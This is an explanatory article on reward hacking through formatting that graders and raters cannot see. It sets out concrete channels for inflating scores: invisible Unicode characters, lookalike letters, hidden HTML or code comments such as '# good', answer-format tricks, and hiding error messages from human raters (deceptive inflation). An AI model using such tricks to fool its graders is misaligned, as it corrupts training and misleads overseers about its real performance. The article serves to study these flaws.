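# Reward hacking through formatting that graders and raters cannot see

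## What each grader receives: characters, tokens and the displayed page

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system in training raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task better. It occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and increasingly does whatever scored higher. Developers train language models partly this way, and they usually grade formatted text.

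Graders do not all receive the same version of an answer. A person reads a page with headings and bold type, while a scoring program or model receives a string of codes, some of which may leave no mark on the page. A feature that one grader cannot see may therefore change another's score, and training can then make that feature more common even though it does not improve the answer.

The evidence comes from two sources that are easy to confuse. In some training runs, a model finds an exploit by itself. In other work, researchers write a test string, give it to a grader and record the score. Such a test can show that the grader has a weakness, but not whether any model would find it in training.

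### Who does the grading

The *policy* is the model being trained. For any prompt, it gives each possible answer some probability, and training changes those probabilities. A *grader* is whatever scores the answers, and a *rater* is a human grader.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three steps of standard RLHF. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they optimize the instruction-following model (the policy) against the reward model, which stands in for the raters.

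A reward model is usually a language model with one small layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number *r*. Training fits these numbers to the raters' choices with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Answer A's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A's score is higher by 2.

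An *LLM judge* does similar work without the extra layer. It is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score an answer or decide whether it is correct.

When a task has a checkable answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead of relying on preferences. The grader is then often a *verifier*, a program or model that compares the policy's answer with a known correct one. The verifier's *false positive rate* is the share of wrong or empty answers that it accepts as correct.

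Many of these training runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and a reward model or reward function scores each one, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average, and makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Lambert notes that in the usual version, every token in an answer gets the same value. Any stray characters in an above-average answer therefore get credit along with the reasoning.

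### From the policy's tokens to the grader's input

A policy answers a question by producing a list of *tokens*, which are numbered entries from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, punctuation marks and single bytes. A decoder turns this list into the *raw output*, the exact sequence of characters before anyone displays or cleans it.

Decoding tokens into text can already lose information. Vocabularies include special tokens that mark structure, such as the end of an answer or the start of a user's turn, and decoders commonly have a setting that omits them from the text. Losing the end marker matters because training setups often cap the length of an answer, and a reward model can give unpredictable scores to answers that the cap cuts off. Lambert's remedy is to score only answers that reach the marker and penalize the rest. A grader that receives only text decoded without the marker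 cannot apply that rule by itself. A rarer loss occurs when the policy emits only some of a character's bytes, in which case the decoder typically inserts a stand-in character that signals an error.

From here the raw output goes different ways, and each grader ends up with its own version, the *grader's view*.

An interface may render the markup before a rater sees it. In Markdown, a light notation that chatbots use often, a number sign at the start of a line makes a heading and paired asterisks make text bold. HTML does the same with tags, and LaTeX turns typed commands into formulas. Rendering replaces the symbols with differences in size, weight and position. It also removes some spacing, since a web browser by default shows ten ordinary spaces in a row as one.

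Some interfaces don't render Markdown, though. Lambert calls the interface for collecting preferences "more of an art than a science" and knows of no open model released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whether a reward model's raters saw a bold heading or a number sign.

A program that computes a reward receives plain characters. Hugging Face's example code extracts the text of each answer and, as a toy objective, rewards answers with more unique letters. A version that counted all distinct characters would give a zero-width space as much credit as the letter q.

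A reward model takes tokens as input, so the text must be tokenized again, and the resulting tokens may differ from the policy's. The GRPO trainer in EasyDeL, a training library, has one tokenizer for the policy and optional separate ones for the reward models. Even with a single tokenizer, decoding an answer to text and encoding it again can change its tokens, because the policy may generate a word as several tokens when the tokenizer would encode it as one.

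The text also goes into a template. A typical template in Lambert wraps each message in markers for the speaker's role and trims the white space at both ends. Python's standard trimming routine removes a no-break space from the end of a message but not a zero-width space, because Unicode does not class the zero-width space as white space.

Of all the graders, an LLM judge receives the most text added around the answers. Lambert reprints a prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, that gives the judge instructions (weigh helpfulness, accuracy and several other qualities, and ignore length), then the user's question, then two rival answers, each between lines marking its start and end. The judge receives Markdown as raw symbols rather than rendered formatting. If an answer contains the text of one of the template's markers, some tokenizers will convert that text into the real marker, which gives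 the prompt an unintended structure.

In RLHF, the rater chooses between two displayed pages, but the reward model learns to predict that choice from the characters behind the pages, including any that the rater could not see.

### Characters that leave no mark

The Unicode standard assigns a number, called a *code point*, to each character in the world's writing systems. Code points are written in hexadecimal after the prefix "U+", so the small letter a is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. UTF-8, the common storage format, uses one to four bytes for each: one for plain English letters, three for most code points from U+0800 to U+FFFF, and four for those above.

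Most characters that people use are visible, but the Unicode standard also includes *format characters*, which are invisible and affect neighbouring characters. The term *invisible character* is broader and covers any character that leaves no visible mark in displayed text or looks like an ordinary space. *Formatting artifact* is broader still and covers any character, space or piece of markup in an output that does not change what the answer says.

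None of these characters exists for mischief. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* documents honest uses for most of the families below.

| Family | Examples | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | U+200B zero-width space, U+200C non-joiner, U+200D joiner, U+2060 word joiner | Allow or forbid a line break, as in Thai or Khmer, which put no spaces between words; control how letters connect in Persian and Indic scripts; build some emoji |
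| No-break spaces | U+00A0 | Keep two words on the same line |
| Variation selectors | U+FE0F | Pick one form of the preceding character, such as the colour version of an emoji |
| Tag characters | U+E0020 to U+E007F | Spell out codes inside certain emoji |
| Direction marks | U+200E, U+200F | Settle the order of text that mixes, say, English with Arabic or Hebrew |
| Lookalike letters | Latin o (U+006F), Cyrillic о (U+043E), Greek ο (U+03BF) | Write ordinary words in their own scripts |

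Lookalike letters differ from the other families because the reader sees a letter but mistakes it for another. The Unicode Consortium accepts the ambiguity because the three letters belong to different scripts and many older encodings encoded them separately.

A variation selector has a defined effect only after characters on published lists. After any other character it changes nothing on the page, so in principle one can follow an ordinary English letter without a reader noticing.

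Invisible characters can hide a good deal of text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) encoded the instruction "Reply VIOLET" in binary, with zero-width spaces as zeros and zero-width non-joiners as ones, and placed it between the first two words of a trivia question. At eight bits per character, the 12-character instruction took 96 invisible characters. Tag characters would need only 12, because each one mirrors a single ASCII character.

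People see only the visible text, while a language model receives tokens from the whole string. *Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting web content from AI crawlers, lists zero-width characters and variation selectors among the invisible characters that can still become token numbers and so alter a model's input. Experiments are needed to determine whether this changes a scoring model's score.

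### Why invisibility depends on the program

No single list of invisible characters holds for every screen. The most useful attempt at one comes from *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on marking documents invisibly so that their owners can later detect whether somebody trained a model on them. The researchers displayed each of the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a table in plain text). They removed any character that showed a glyph or disturbed the layout, which left 130. For example, they removed the Arabic number sign, U+0600, because it prints a visible sign, and U+202E, which forces text to run from right to left, because it rearranges the line.

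Li and colleagues warn that "invisibility may be context-dependent", and they later dropped nine more direction controls for their main experiments, leaving an alphabet of 121. Unicode classifies no-break spaces as spaces and variation selectors as combining marks, so neither group was among the 235 characters they screened. The figure of 130 is best read as the result of one screening on three displays, and a rater could also miss characters that the screening didn't cover.

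Their follow-up tests support the warning. In a PDF set in DejaVu Sans, only 20 of the 130 characters both stayed invisible and came back when a program extracted the text. With Helvetica, the file held just 2. Copying the text by hand returned all 20 in Evince and Gmail's viewer, 19 in Chrome, 6 in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox. Two graders could therefore receive different strings from the same PDF, depending on how someone extracted the text.

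Chat interfaces differ as well. Li and colleagues put each of 130 characters between an A and a B and asked three public chatbots to repeat the text. DeepSeek reproduced all of them. Le Chat did too from a typed message, but from a file its reply contained visible escape codes instead. ChatGPT reproduced 32 from a message and 33 from a file.

Plain text records content and leaves appearance to the program that displays it. The Unicode Consortium states that there is no expectation that two programs will make the same text look alike. Some characters also change with the page layout. A soft hyphen (U+00AD) commonly stays hidden until its word breaks across two lines, so the same answer may show a hyphen in a narrow column and not in a wide one. A zero-width space can open a slight gap when a program stretches the letters to fill a line. A program may also have a "Show Hidden" mode that gives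 such characters a visible sign, as the Unicode Consortium mentions for variation selectors. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) recommends using a hexadecimal editor, which displays a file's raw bytes, to find text hidden in zero-width characters.

Whether a reader can notice a lookalike letter depends on the installed fonts, while a mixed-script detector uses only the script label that Unicode gives each letter. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) compared these two checks on watermarks made of lookalike letters in 40 languages. The checks disagreed often enough that no single stealth score could describe a language. For example, every rater may miss a Cyrillic о in an English word, even though a program can find it easily.

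### Markup that hides text

Markup can hide whole sentences written in ordinary characters. The Unicode Consortium describes HTML and TeX as plain text with markup mixed into the same stream. A later step has to separate the content from the markup, and graders differ in whether and how this happens.

The simplest way to hide text is to put it in a comment. In HTML, anything between `<!--` and `-->` is a note for people editing the page, and the browser doesn't display it. LaTeX ignores the rest of a line after a percent sign. A page can also contain hidden elements, which a style rule keeps the browser from displaying. Web designers often use these, for instance for menus that open on a click. White text on a white background is a cruder method. The browser still draws the text, so it takes up room and may leave a suspicious gap, and selecting it with the mouse usually reveals it.

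A grader that works from the raw output receives all of this. A rater who views the rendered page sees none of it, and neither does a model that grades a screenshot. A tool that extracts a page's text and discards the styling will normally drop the comment, may or may not drop the hidden element, and will keep the white text, which then looks like any other sentence in the answer.

The trick can also fail because many chat programs don't render HTML inside Markdown, for security reasons. Some delete the tags, and others display them as plain text, so the rater sees the comment that was supposed to be invisible.

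### One answer in three versions

A policy might answer an addition problem with a Markdown heading and one short sentence that has a zero-width space just before the full stop.

| Version | Contents |
|---|---|
| The rater's page | The word "Result" in large type, and under it: The sum is 12. |
| The characters | `# Result`, a line break, `The sum is 12`, then U+200B, then `.` |
| The tokens (roughly) | `#`, ` Result`, a line break, `The`, ` sum`, ` is`, ` 12`, one to three tokens for U+200B, `.` |

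Counting spaces, the raw output has 24 characters and the rater's page has 20. Rendering turns the number sign, the space after it and the line break into layout, and the zero-width space does not appear.

The token row is approximate because tokenizers differ. In UTF-8 the zero-width space takes three bytes, E2 80 8B. A tokenizer that works on bytes may have a single entry for that sequence. Otherwise it splits the character into smaller pieces, at worst one token per byte. Li and colleagues inserted each of their 130 characters after the letter A and counted how many tokens it added in ten public tokenizers. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 11 characters added one token, 13 added two, 42 added three and 64 added four, an average of a little over three. A single character that the rater cannot see can therefore take up as much of a model's input as several ordinary words.

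Some tokenizers were exceptions. The tokenizer of t5-small, an older and much smaller Google model, produced no token for six of the characters, so a grader built on it would not receive those six, and neither would a rater. The tokenizer of the related flan-t5-small merged six characters with the A before them, which left the token count unchanged.

Suppose a verifier extracts the text between "is" and the full stop in the example and compares it with the known answer, 12. The extracted text is 12 followed by U+200B, which does not equal 12 as a string, and trying to convert it to a number in Python raises an error. The verifier will mark a correct answer wrong unless the pipeline includes *cleaning*, a step that converts outputs to a standard form before grading.

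## When a feature nobody sees can raise the score

A grader can respond only to the version of an answer that reaches it. For an output *y*, the score is

$$R(y) = g(v(y))$$

where *v(y)* is the grader's view of the output and *g* is the rule that turns that view into a number. Rendering an answer as a screenshot is part of *v*, while a reward model's tendency to give longer answers higher scores is part of *g*. Many training runs add together the scores of several graders, each with its own view. An invisible character can then change the total if even one of them receives it.

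Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave RLHF the same structure. In their model an AI assistant produces a sequence of events *s*, such as everything that happens on a computer during a software installation. A person observes only part of it, *O(s)*, and has to guess the rest. If *G* is the true value of a sequence and *B* stands for the person's beliefs about what lies behind each observation, RLHF learns the value

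$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (B \cdot G)(O(s))$$

Here *O* corresponds to *v*, and *B·G*, the value the person expects given the observation, corresponds to *g*. Lang and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, a policy is optimal under RLHF if it maximizes how good its work looks to the person.

Whether training can directly reward an unseen feature depends on who fails to see it. If people miss a character but an automated grader reads it, training can reinforce the character directly. If the grader doesn't see something, it can't raise the score, though a defect there can go unpenalized. A feature that no grader gives any weight can still become more common, by chance or as a side effect of training on something else.

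### When only the automated grader sees the feature

If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers that contain a zero-width space, training will reinforce those answers just as it would reinforce better reasoning.

The raters' choices could in principle prevent this, since raters have no reason to prefer a character they cannot see. If two copies of an answer differ only by a zero-width space, they look the same on the page, so raters should pick each about half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits those choices best by giving both copies the same score.

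But raters seldom compare such copies. They usually compare two separately written answers that differ in wording, length and correctness, and most of these contain no zero-width space. Such data barely constrain how the reward model treats the character. If it happened to occur more often in the preferred answers, say because a stronger model wrote them, the reward model could learn to raise the score for it. The proof by Lang and colleagues assumes unlimited comparisons, from which a reward model would learn to ignore whatever raters cannot see. Real preference datasets are finite, so they don't guarantee this.

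*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) documented a system that exploited a channel of this kind. CycleGAN translates images from one style to another. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, with one network, *F*, turning photographs into maps and a second, *G*, turning maps into photographs. Other networks checked whether the results looked like real maps and photographs. The training objective also penalized any difference between a photograph *x* and its reconstruction *G(F(x))*. This penalty was meant to make *F* show the photograph's content visibly in the map.

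The map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. Yet the reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. One perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When the researchers amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in areas that had looked empty. *F* had encoded the missing details there, and *G* had learned to decode them.

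Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the pattern. The researchers could also add a faint signal to almost any map and make *G* produce an aerial photograph of their choice.

CycleGAN's training had two advantages that reinforcement learning on text usually lacks. It calculated how a tiny change to each pixel would alter the penalty, so *F* could move towards the hidden pattern in small steps. It also trained *G* at the same time, and Chu and colleagues observed that *G* became easier to influence as training went on. A language model's grader usually stays fixed and returns only a score for a finished answer, so the policy has to produce the feature by chance before training can reinforce it.

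### When the grader's view leaves the feature out

Two outputs that look identical to a grader get the same score. If the grader receives only a screenshot, adding or deleting an HTML comment therefore doesn't change the score.

A policy can still raise its score by hiding a flaw. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs graphics drivers and can redirect error messages to `/dev/null`, where Unix systems discard them. A person who sees no error message cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install the drivers or tried, failed and hid the message. If the person takes the clean log as a good sign, hiding the message raises the score, and the assistant learns to hide it. Similarly, policies graded from screenshots can leave defects in parts of a file that the image does not show.

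The researchers call it *deceptive inflation* when the policy makes people overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would. Its counterpart is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up some real value to make a better impression, for example by producing overly detailed logs. The researchers prove that if observations are deterministic and RLHF produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy shows at least one of these behaviours.

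More feedback from raters who see the same limited information does not necessarily help. Even if developers know exactly what a rater believes and correct for it, the feedback only sometimes determines the true value of each outcome. When it leaves several answers possible, the ambiguity can be large enough to permit arbitrarily poor policies, according to Lang and colleagues.

### What training needs in order to learn an exploit

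A flaw in a grader leads to an exploit only if the policy comes across the flaw and training reinforces the behaviour often enough to overcome whatever holds the policy close to its starting point. Simple arithmetic shows how hard each condition is to meet.

**Discovery.** If a policy produces some feature with probability *p* in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* answers is

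$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

A run with 1,000 training steps, 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt produces 512,000 answers. A feature with a probability of one in a million per answer has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in that run. If the probability is one in a hundred million, the chance is about 0.5%, and it would take about 69 million answers to reach a 50% chance.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that *p* is constant. Variation in *p* between prompts matters little, because for rare features the result depends almost entirely on the average *p*. But some sampling settings reduce *p* to zero by excluding the least likely tokens.

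The value of *p* also depends on what counts as the feature, and a grader rarely rewards only one exact string. If a reward model gives extra score for a zero-width space anywhere in an answer, *p* is the combined probability of every answer that contains one, which is much higher than the probability of any particular answer. A hundred variants, each with a probability of one in a hundred million, have a combined probability of one in a million. Some exploits need almost no luck. An empty answer only requires the policy to stop immediately, which may help explain why policies have learned in training to submit blank answers.

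**Reinforcement.** GRPO turns the rewards in a group into *advantages*, which determine how strongly each answer becomes more or less likely. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, gives the standard formula, which comes from the DeepSeekMath paper that introduced GRPO:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose one answer in a group of eight fools the verifier and gets a reward of 1, while the other seven get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The answer that fooled the verifier gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38.

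These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. With the sample version, which divides by seven, they become about 2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of GRPO, notes that this convention and the group size both affect the estimate. For rewards of 0 and 1, *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the advantage of a successful answer as √((1−*q*)/*q*), where *q* is the fraction of answers that score 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a success more strongly when it is rarer within its group, and a single success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9.

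Dividing by the standard deviation can make a tiny gap in reward count as much as the difference between right and wrong. This effect is less obvious, but it matters more for formatting. If a reward model gives seven answers 0.70 and the eighth 0.71, perhaps because of a stray character, the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38. *OR Else* sets a floor under the standard deviation to handle values near zero. A floor of 0.01 would cut the advantage in this example from 2.65 to about 0.88, but a much lower floor would leave it unchanged.

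*EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem in runs that combine accuracy with minor rewards for length or format. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, accuracy cancels out and only the minor rewards distinguish them. A wrong answer can then get a positive advantage just because it is shorter. The paper identifies this as a route to reward hacking and uses binary rewards wherever possible.

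One rewarded answer is not enough to make a feature common. GRPO normally clips its updates, which leaves little incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in a single update. If each success multiplied a feature's probability by 1.2, the first would raise it from 1 in a million to 1.2 in a million, and reaching 10% would take about 63 successes. Real training is less regular, because an update for one prompt also changes behaviour on others. But the arithmetic suggests that training will much more readily amplify a feature the policy already produces occasionally. In the run described above, a feature with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about once every two steps.

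Many training runs restrain the policy by penalizing it for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They subtract from the reward β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains β as setting how much reward the policy loses for making answers likely that were unlikely under the reference policy.

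The policy that does best under this trade-off has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. One maximizes the expected reward minus the penalty, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

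so the best policy is proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β). It follows that if an output scores higher than all its alternatives by Δ, and the alternatives score the same as one another, training to the optimum multiplies the output's odds by exp(Δ/β). Raising the odds from 10⁻⁸ to 1, which makes the output as likely as everything else together, takes a gain of 18.4β.

| Odds under the reference policy | Gain needed for odds of 1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.001 |
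|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9β | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8β | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4β | 0.92 | 0.018 |

At β = 0.05, an exploit that raises the reward from 0 to 1 exceeds even the highest of these thresholds. A stray character that adds 0.1 to the reward falls far short, because it multiplies the odds by only about 7. At β = 0.001, the same character would appear in almost every output.

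The table describes the optimum, which a real run may never reach, particularly if the policy never samples the output. It also treats all the alternatives as equal. Under a verifier that gives 1 for any accepted answer, an exploit has no advantage over a correct answer, and the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the reference policy. The exploit increases the reward on problems that the policy cannot otherwise solve. As with discovery, the relevant odds are those of the whole class of outputs with the rewarded feature, which may be far higher than the odds of any single string.

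Some developers remove the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve math problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration, following the earlier method DAPO. It also raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Both changes help a policy discover new ways of reasoning, and they would equally help it pick up a rewarded formatting artifact.

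### Habits that spread without a reward

Under the same formula, two answers with equal scores should keep their relative odds. A character that no grader rewards would therefore stay about as common as before, unless it tended to appear in answers that score well for other reasons.

In practice, under GRPO, a character that happens to appear in the only successful answer in a group shares that answer's advantage of 2.65. If the character has no connection with success, these chance effects should roughly cancel over many groups. They may not cancel exactly in a finite run, though, and a character that becomes slightly more common has more chances to appear in successful answers and be reinforced again.

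Training also tends to narrow the range of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which concentrates the policy on a few outcomes, while the KL penalty only works against this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that with a small β a policy can collapse towards a handful of valid outputs, since a language model can easily learn to repeat one valid answer token by token. The spacing and punctuation in the surviving answers would then become the norm, even though no grader preferred them.

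Clipping may also add a bias. With a 20% limit, one update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 0.1% to 0.12%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses experiments in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics after training on random rewards. It also discusses one explanation, that this asymmetry amplified answers the model already favoured, but stresses that findings on the subject conflict. If the explanation is right, a typographic habit could strengthen even under a random reward.

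Model outputs contain odd typography with no known link to any reward. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), a linguistic study of model-written text, found eight characters used as apostrophes, including the acute accent, the grave accent and the prime symbol. The researchers noticed only because their searches for contractions were missing cases, and they had to write a search pattern that covered all eight.

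### The narrow no-break spaces in o3 and o4-mini

A more prominent example came in April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Rumi, an academic integrity start-up, reported that the models' longer outputs, such as essays, contained narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in place of ordinary spaces. On most screens the two look alike. Rumi did not find the characters in the output of the older GPT-4o, and suggested that they might be a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-written.

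*Unseen Marks*, a commentary by the analyst firm Aragon Research, reports that OpenAI told Rumi the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", not a watermark. Aragon Research was not fully persuaded, because the characters appeared in a systematic pattern. But it also pointed out that anyone can remove them with find-and-replace, which would make them a poor watermark.

Ordinary typesetting would also produce a systematic pattern. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025), an online discussion of Rumi's report, commenters noted that the spaces in Rumi's examples appeared where a careful typesetter might put them to keep two parts of a phrase on one line, as in "2.5 billion", "Title I" and "FY 2025". A model could have learned this from professionally typeset text in its training data. That would explain the placement without any reward, but not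 why Rumi found no such spaces in GPT-4o, which presumably also learned from plenty of typeset text.

Reinforcement learning could account for the change between models, as OpenAI's reply implies. OpenAI says in *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* that it continued to scale up reinforcement learning while developing o3. But the reported explanation identifies only a stage of training, in which several mechanisms could have operated. A reward model or LLM judge might have given higher scores to text with the character. Training might instead have reinforced a careful, publication-like style because answers written in it had content that scored well, and the spaces came with the style. Or the habit might have become more common by chance among answers that scored the same.

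*OpenAI's o3*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, fits the drift account somewhat better. It argues that the new kind of training made models better at achieving outcomes and worse at language, and mentions a case in which o3 put an invalid non-ASCII dash into code. A coding verifier is unlikely to reward a dash that breaks a program. However, the essay also speculates that OpenAI relied heavily on LLM judges to train o3. Those judges would have received the raw characters, so they could have rewarded the dash directly.

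In a later report about GPT-5 on OpenAI's community forum, a user named Patrik complained that the character now appeared in table headers, headings and sometimes regular prose. Typesetting conventions for numbers and titles would not explain most of those places. In Patrik's chat program, the character was visible as a gap about a fifth as wide as a normal space, which made the text hard to read. Another user had the same trouble and resorted to telling the model not to use the character.

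Patrik also found that the character is a single token in OpenAI's tokenizer. A policy can therefore produce it by choosing one token in place of another, which is far more likely to arise than a sequence of several rare tokens. This helps the habit spread, whether or not it is rewarded. Participants in the thread guessed that the character had contaminated the training data, but offered no evidence.

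These reports show that certain models produced the narrow no-break space, and they say secondhand that OpenAI blamed reinforcement learning. None of them shows that a grader rewarded the character. To find out whether one did, we would need to know which graders received it, how its frequency changed during training and, most importantly, how otherwise identical outputs scored with and without it.

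### The goblins, a habit with a reward behind it

OpenAI later published evidence closer to this kind about another habit. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a particular reward signal.

The first clear sign came after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and investigators found it concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality instructed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

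With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

This is much stronger evidence than any for the narrow no-break space, but it is not a controlled test. Two outputs for the same task can differ in many ways, and those with goblins were perhaps more playful in general, which the reward was meant to encourage. Scoring the same output with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would separate the effect of the word from that of general playfulness. The distinction may matter little for training, since GRPO-style credit would reinforce the word in either case.

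The habit then spread to outputs where the Nerdy reward did not apply. As creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which it reused some model-written outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and the next model became even more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics.

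Such reuse also weakens the restraint of a KL penalty, because the penalty then holds the new policy close to a model that already has the habit. If fine-tuning on model outputs raises the habit's odds in the next reference policy from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, the reward gain needed to bring the new policy's odds to 1 falls from 18.4β to 6.9β.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still had the habit, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. Users and employees had been able to report the goblins because they could read them. An invisible text character could spread from one reward into later models in the same way, and people would notice it only if someone inspected the raw output.

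## How scoring models react to text that people cannot see

The reports on the narrow no-break space do not compare scores for the same output with and without the character. Researchers have made similar comparisons for other changes, including some that a reader would never notice.

### Lookalike letters, quotation marks and added spaces

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models. Seven give each answer a number, and the other three are language models that read both answers and pick one, much as an LLM judge does. The test items came from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A model gets an item right if it ranks the better answer higher, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers applied 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking, and counted how many items the models still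 got right.

The table shows four of the changes and four of the models. The first two models give numbers and the last two pick a winner.

| Change to the prompt and both answers | GRM 8B | Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B | Self-taught Evaluator 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks at each end | 92% → 92% | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% | 92% → 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 90% → 88% | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% | 89% → 88% |
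| A letter deleted from 30% of words | 90% → 84% | 91% → 88% | 92% → 90% | 91% → 87% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 51% | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% | 91% → 59% |

(The starting figures vary because some changes apply only to some items.)

Added spaces lowered every model's performance by only one or two points, and quotation marks made almost no difference. Lookalike letters lowered performance by 20 to 39 points, which left the GRM model little better than chance.

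The lookalike letters did far more damage than the missing letters, even though a reader would notice only the missing ones. Tokenization probably explains much of the difference. The word "shark" is common in training text and is often a single token, but a Cyrillic "а" in the middle breaks it into pieces that rarely occur together. The comparison is inexact because Wu and colleagues limited the typing errors to 30% of words and mention no such limit for lookalike letters.

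Some graders cope well with visible errors. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that spelling mistakes noticeably affected an LLM-based system's scores for written responses only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong.

These figures are seriously limited as evidence about reward hacking because the researchers changed both answers in each pair. Suppose ten quotation marks add the same bonus *b* to any answer's score. The better answer then scores *r*₁ + *b* and the worse one *r*₂ + *b*, so the ranking stays the same. In training, however, an answer with the quotation marks would be compared with answers without them, and the bonus would count in full. A stable ranking therefore doesn't rule out a feature that raises scores. A large loss of accuracy isn't proof of one either, since lookalike letters may lower every score and scramble the order.

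Wu and colleagues also found that some changes with little effect on the ranking still shifted the raw scores drastically. They suggest that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

### Answer formats, comments and code that never runs

One test by Wu and colleagues shows a format raising scores. In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the correct solution gives its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, while the incorrect solution puts its answer under the Markdown heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore do well on these items by recognizing the box. When they swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from above 95% to 73%.

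The new format lowered the raw scores of correct solutions and raised those of incorrect ones. The effect on accuracy varied a lot between models. A larger Skywork model dropped from 91% to 71%, while InternLM2 changed by only about a point. Even at 73%, the correct solution still scored higher most of the time.

A rater looking at the rendered page could see the box, but a policy could easily find this exploit because models trained on mathematics already use `\boxed{}` routinely.

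Comments in program code are a closer parallel to hidden text. Python ignores anything after a number sign on a line, so a comment reaches a grader that reads the code but has no effect when a verifier runs it. The researchers added the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct programs and "# good" to each line of the incorrect ones. One model's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%, and that of the most resistant of the ten models fell from 98% to 63%. When both programs carried "# bad", accuracy changed by seven points or less for eight of the ten models. The models were evidently using the difference between the labels, but the test does not show whether they rewarded "good", penalized "bad", or did both.

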